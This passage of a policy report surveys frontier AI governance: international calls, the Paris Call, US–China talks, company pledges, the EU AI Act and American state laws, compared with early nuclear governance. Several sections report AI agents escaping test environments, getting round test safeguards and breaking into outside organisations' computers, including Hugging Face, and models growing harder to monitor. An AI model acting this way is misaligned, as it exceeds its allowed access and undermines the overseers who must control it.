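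The proposal with the most support came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. Its signatories want companies to submit models to mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

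The list has 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports often gave the number of countries as 22, and it later passed thirty. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland were not among the signatories at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Stubb said there that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but was keeping other forms open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take it up, because they are smaller and more focused. Both men evidently expected the American objection and tried to accommodate it.

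On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported that month. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American representative at the session firmly opposed global management of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, while China wanted restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served an attempt by certain major powers to keep their technological lead through monopoly. Both governments were arguing in line with their interests, since the leading country has more to lose from common limits. The United States also led in nuclear weapons in 1946, but at that time it proposed international control.

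In November, UN members split over a resolution to support the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Russia proposed it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) dates the vote to 24 November, counts 42 abstentions and lists Brazil, China and India among the supporters. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) counts 47 abstentions and reports objections from the United States and the European Union.

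According to the Russian delegation, Western states disliked the passages on sharing technology with poorer countries and preventing a few states and companies from monopolising AI. This is only Russia's account, but it fits how states voted. Many of the 57 opponents had accepted the panel in February, so they were probably objecting to Russia's terms for it rather than its existence. The full Assembly is due to make the final decision in December 2026.

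### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered a smaller group of about fifty participants, some by video, on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and executives of seven AI companies. The meeting followed up on contacts between political leaders and company heads at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

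It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories undertook to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control;
- publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository;
- strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

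Developers of advanced models also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Far fewer governments signed than attended. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the same six governments, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, and adds four civil society organisations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter,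 but Japan isn't on the Canadian list. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could supervise models in different ways. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Britain isn't on the list either, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting and said he would put AI near the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Libnanews (2026) reported.

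The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to combine company commitments with an international response. Sixteen companies had already made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, so the new element was that companies and heads of government signed the same text. Libnanews notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

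### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their most direct talks outside these forums, beginning under Biden. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went further on paper at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September 2026. According to both official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments are establishing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where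 it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported, while Xi spoke of always keeping it under human control.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings. A week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

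The obvious comparison for a US–China AI incident channel is the White House–Kremlin hotline. An annex to the June 1963 agreement specified the cable route and the teleprinters, and the line was working by the end of August. An AI channel needs more preparation, because the American and Chinese governments first have to learn about an incident inside a private company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be one trigger.

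Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC. In his speech there, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said, according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The same day, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

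The gap between the United States and China may be narrower than the speeches suggest. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. Trump's administration seems willing to accept understandings with China while rejecting any rule set by a world body.

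Governments can easily reach or drop an understanding of this kind. The agreement on military decisions is broader than the one Biden and Xi made on nuclear weapons in 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks. It is unclear whether the round of dialogue that both governments had promised for November took place.

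### The sequence

The table gives the date of founding, launch or signature. If a government announced an institute before opening it, the table gives the date of the announcement.

| Date | Body or meeting | Members or signatories | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | UK | A government team to test models |
| 1 November 2023 | US institute announced | US | Testing and guidelines, with leaders from February 2024 |
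| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Declaration on catastrophic risk; scientific review |
| 2 November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK | Permanent successor to the taskforce |
| 24 January 2024 | EU AI Office | EU | Body to carry out the AI Act |
| 14 February 2024 | Japanese institute | Japan | Evaluation methods and guidance |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Plan to link institutes; promise to define severe risks |
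| May 2024 | Singaporean institute | Singapore | New role for a university research centre |
| 12 November 2024 | Canadian institute | Canada | Research and testing |
| 20–21 November 2024 | International Network | 9 countries and the EU | Joint tests and research funds |
| 27 November 2024 | South Korean institute | South Korea | Research and testing in a state laboratory |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | First full report; second in February 2026 |
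| 30 January 2025 | Indian institute announced | India | Network of research organisations |
| 31 January 2025 | French institute announced | France | Joint work by four existing bodies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | 61 countries, without the US and UK | Statement on access, energy and jobs |
| 26 August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Yearly evidence report and meeting, the first in July 2026 |
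| 25 November 2025 | Australian institute announced | Australia | Testing; agreement with the UK in May 2026 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | Declaration and voluntary initiatives |
| 21 September 2026 | Finland–Norway call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Request to explore an international institution |
| 25 September 2026 | US–China dialogue | US and China | Agreement on talks and an incident channel |
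| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 6 governments and 10 companies on the Canadian list | Promises on evaluation and incident reports |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | US and China | Unwritten understanding on military AI |
| 24 November 2026 | UN committee vote on the panel and dialogue | 79 in favour, 57 against | Draft resolution for the full Assembly |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva summit (planned) | Open | Priorities of prosperity and safe use |

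## Company promises and laws on frontier AI

Governments obtained promises from AI companies well before they passed laws on frontier AI. On 21 July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

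The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They set no risk thresholds and intended the promises to last only until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

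The best evidence on compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the signatories on what they had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its word. It doesn't prove neglect, because a company may have good security and sensibly say little about it.

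### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more precise and more international. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and most of the large American developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to name the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that level, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

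Anyone can check whether a framework exists. By the end of 2025, twenty companies had signed the commitments, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months and published it in August.

It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and not publishing safety information until weeks later. Google maintained that it was keeping its promises, and the commitments did not specify who would settle the disagreement.

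Anthropic is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and would instead publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

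There is a serious argument for the change, since a company that stops alone may leave the lead to rivals with weaker safeguards. But competition is the main reason a pause would be hard, and a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is hard. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competitors, but nobody could enforce those commitments or the company's own pledge.

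### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump obtained a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to have:

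- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

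The auditor is the main advance since 2023, when companies promised outside testing of models but not outside checks on their management. The signatories can still choose not to comply, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". Two months is too short a time to judge compliance. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, as plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

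### Binding rules outside the United States

China's government was the first to impose binding rules on generative AI. Its Interim Measures, issued in July 2023, took effect on 15 August, before any country had an AI safety institute. Companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must keep out illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. It can order companies to suspend services and can penalize them under older data and cybersecurity laws. Later rules require labels on AI-generated material and, since July 2026, regulate services that imitate human companions.

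Chinese officials could act quickly because they needed no parliamentary vote and already had a regulator with control over the internet. Their main concern was chatbot output that reached the public, and the 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The measures are evidence of how quickly a state can regulate AI products, but weaker evidence of how quickly it can address catastrophic risk.

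The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

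South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect thirteen months later. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medicine and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also assess and manage risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would probably not deter a large developer, although public criticism might.

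The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The treaty covers public authorities and leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. It does not apply to national defence and imposes no fines. It takes effect only after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

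### State laws in America

California was the first American state to enact a law aimed at frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, though most of its duties fall on those that earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. They must also release safety information with each new model, report critical incidents within fifteen days, and protect employees who disclose dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

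SB 53 turns part of the Seoul commitments into law in California. It makes publishing a framework compulsory, and a regulator can punish a company that ignores its own. However, the company still writes the framework and may legally weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for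 later ones. The main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

Illinois joined them in 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Crowell & Moring singles out among the state laws because it requires safety audits as well as disclosure. According to the firm, California passed new laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Californian legislators had been working on the idea since 2025 in SB 813. The sponsor's original version of that bill would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits.

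The table gives three dates for each law with a known timetable, because the gap between them varies a great deal.

| Law | Adopted | First main duties | First power to enforce | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Suspension of service; fines under other laws |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
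| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Fines from January 2027 at the earliest | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Federal orders without a federal law

President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that imposed a binding rule on frontier AI companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they protected it and the results of their safety tests. The government could not use the order to stop a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed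 it. The Californian and South Korean laws use the same computing threshold.

Trump's administration then tried to limit regulation by the states, and wanted Congress to override state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump responded that December with Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

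An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and parts of this one soon fell behind schedule. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes that the Commerce Department's list of offending state laws was overdue. Political pressure had more effect. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

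In May 2026, Trump administration officials discussed requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. The discussions followed Anthropic's preview of Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, set up a voluntary review instead. Developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, but they don't need permission to release it.

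Members of Congress have written stricter proposals. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two representatives introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above the 10^26 threshold and would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

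Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her version would let states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

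When supporters and opponents of federal preemption of state AI laws debated in Washington on 1 December, Congress had passed neither a preemption law nor a comprehensive AI law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for one national standard, arguing that differing state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, objected to any three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Both arguments have some merit, but the cost to small firms is a weak objection to laws like SB 53, since few small firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

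### Why the EU needed five years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applications, and added no requirements for most others. A model that can write poems, computer code and job references has no single use, so it didn't fit the scheme.

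EU governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023. The final negotiations nearly broke down that November, when France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

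| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Governments add general-purpose AI | 6 December 2022 | 19 |
| Governments and Parliament agree | 9 December 2023 | 31 |
| Governments give final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |

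Legislators took 37 of the 63 months, and the other 26 passed between final approval and enforcement. The 63-month figure slightly overstates the wait for frontier AI rules, because those for general-purpose models were a late addition that nobody had proposed in 2021. Counted from December 2022, the wait was 43 months. But negotiators could add the new rules to a bill already in progress, and starting afresh might have taken longer.

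The 26 months gave the Commission time to hire staff for its new AI Office and companies time to learn what counted as compliance. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025, three weeks before those duties began. Companies may comply in other ways. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most of the leading Western developers signed the code but Meta refused.

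For another year, companies had legal duties but the European Commission had no power to enforce them. The Commission says its staff used the time for "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers explained how they assessed risks and officials pressed them to do better. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, describes this period as very cooperative.

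Cooperation worked less well when a company did not want to give the Commission what it asked for. European officials spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman promised that the EU would get that access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Until then, officials worried about the model's risks could only ask for access, even though the Act had been in force for well over a year.

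The AI Office's powers are still incomplete. It will supervise models released before August 2025 only from August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). Legislators have also postponed other parts of the Act, which the EU had spent more than three years passing. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin. It postponed those rules to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

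The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It added one prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

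### The first use of the EU's powers

The AI Office can now demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It started with the mildest of these powers, demanding information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the earlier date is more likely.

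The Office sent requests to more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks, so the Office asked them for the summaries and an account of how they follow copyright law. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use after release. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

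The hardest cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

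It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because legislators excluded research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, so an escape would not count. The Commission's position seems stronger if the provider was already selling the same model in Europe, since the duties to manage its risks would then apply. If the lawyers are right, the EU's main law on frontier AI has a gap at the stage when an untested model may be most dangerous.

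The duty to report incidents is also vague. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make fully clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI sent no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

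Staffing may limit what the EU AI Office can do next. It has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

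In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to verify the computing power and test results that companies declare, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

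## Where to start the clocks

To say how long governments took to respond to a technology, one first has to decide what they were responding to. Four kinds of start event are plausible:

- A scientific breakthrough makes the technology conceivable. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. For AI, one candidate is September 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Another is June 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.
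- A first working demonstration proves that engineers can build the thing. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. The AI candidates are two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3 (May 2020) and GPT-4 (March 2023).
- A public shock brings the technology to the notice of people outside the field, as Hiroshima did in August 1945 and ChatGPT did after its release on 30 November 2022.
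- A first grave harm kills many people or does damage on a similar scale. For nuclear weapons this was Hiroshima again. For AI, people disagree about whether it has happened yet.

Trinity and Hiroshima were only three weeks apart, so the choice of start event hardly affects the nuclear figures unless the clock starts at the discovery of fission. The choice matters more for AI, where the possible start events are spread over more than ten years.

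The table compares three pairs of institutions, measuring time in completed months. It pairs UNAEC with the British AI Safety Institute, because neither had binding authority, and the US Atomic Energy Act with the EU AI Act's entry into force. It pairs the IAEA with the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, because both involve checks across many countries.

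| Start event | UNAEC or UK institute | Atomic Energy Act or EU AI Act | IAEA or EU enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | | | |
| Fission, December 1938 | 85 | 91 | 223 |
| Trinity, July 1945 | 6 | 12 | 144 |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | 5 | 11 | 143 |
| **AI** | | | |
| Image-recognition result, September 2012 | 133 | 142 | 166 |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 76 | 85 | 109 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 41 | 50 | 74 |
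| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 11 | 20 | 44 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | 16 | 40 |

If the clocks start at Hiroshima and ChatGPT, governments moved faster on nuclear energy than on AI. They founded the first nuclear body in 5 months, against 11 for AI, and passed the first law in 11 months, against 20. If the clocks start at a breakthrough instead, the result depends on which AI breakthrough is chosen. The UN Atomic Energy Commission came 85 months after the discovery of fission. Britain's AI Safety Institute came 133 months after the 2012 ImageNet contest and 76 months after the transformer, so AI governance looks slow from the first starting point and slightly fast from the second. Similarly, the AI Act took longer than the Atomic Energy Act if counted from the 2012 contest, but less time if counted from the transformer.

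Starting the two clocks from different kinds of event can produce almost any result. A writer can make AI governance look fast by comparing the 11 months from ChatGPT to the British institute with the 85 months from the discovery of fission to UNAEC, or slow by comparing the 133 months from the 2012 contest to the institute with the 5 months from Hiroshima to UNAEC.

Some of these gaps are so short that the choice of milestone also matters. The Moscow communiqué that proposed UNAEC came out on 27 December 1945, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's chronology. That was 143 days after Hiroshima. The British government announced its AI taskforce, the forerunner of its institute, 145 days after the release of ChatGPT. Measured by these announcements, the two responses were almost equally fast. China's rules on generative AI took effect eight months after ChatGPT's release, three months quicker than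 the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima, although those rules mainly concern what chatbots tell the public.

### Is AI's Trinity still ahead?

Every AI start date in the table would be too early if AI today is at the stage nuclear physics had reached between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory. Hatz observes that those years implicitly serve as an analogy for AI today, because many researchers expect far more powerful systems soon. On this view, ChatGPT was closer to a laboratory result than to a bomb, and governments founded today's AI institutions before AI's equivalent of the bomb.

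One candidate for that event is the full automation of AI research, after which AI systems would design their successors without human help. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the claim that the leading companies are close to this. It found evidence of rapid progress, but also found that much less is understood about how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

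If AI's counterpart to the Trinity test is still ahead, the British institute will have been founded more than three years before it. The nearest American equivalent in the 1940s, the Interim Committee of senior officials who advised on the bomb, was meeting by mid-May 1945, two months before Trinity. By this measure, AI governance started much earlier than nuclear governance did.

Nobody can check the claim. Until the event happens, the lead grows by a month every month, whatever the institutions do. And if powerful AI arrives gradually, people could go on calling today's institutions early indefinitely. But the claim does raise the question of what anyone had done about nuclear weapons before they existed, which a count from Hiroshima leaves out.

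### Nuclear governance before the bomb

The first person to try was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. In London in September 1933, he realised that if some element released more than one neutron for each neutron that hit it, the reaction could multiply and might power a bomb. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and two years later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

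*New report* (2015), from MIRI, an American institute that studies the risks of AI, summarises a case study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace. She could not establish whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and concluded that it did neither. Officials had a reasonable excuse for ignoring it. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that the patent depended on a nuclear process nobody had yet observed, and that people who took Szilard for a crank in 1934 were perhaps right.

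Fission turned out to be that process. Weart notes in a history of the episode that by the time Hahn discovered it, Szilard alone had been concentrating on the problem for more than five years. In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists in several countries not to publish anything on chain reactions. In New York he and Edward Teller outvoted Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish, and Fermi accepted the decision. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in *Nature* in March and April. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the April paper and started a secret project immediately afterwards.

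Szilard had more success keeping later results out of print. He persuaded Fermi to withhold the finding that graphite works well in a reactor, and in 1940 he persuaded another physicist to delay a paper on the route to plutonium. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced this choice. He also notes that Soviet scientists had published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently never noticed.

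Szilard also alerted the American government, by helping to draft the letter from Albert Einstein that reached President Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. A government committee on uranium met ten days later. This is faster than anything in the table, but the committee's job was to find out whether a bomb or a reactor was feasible, not how to control one.

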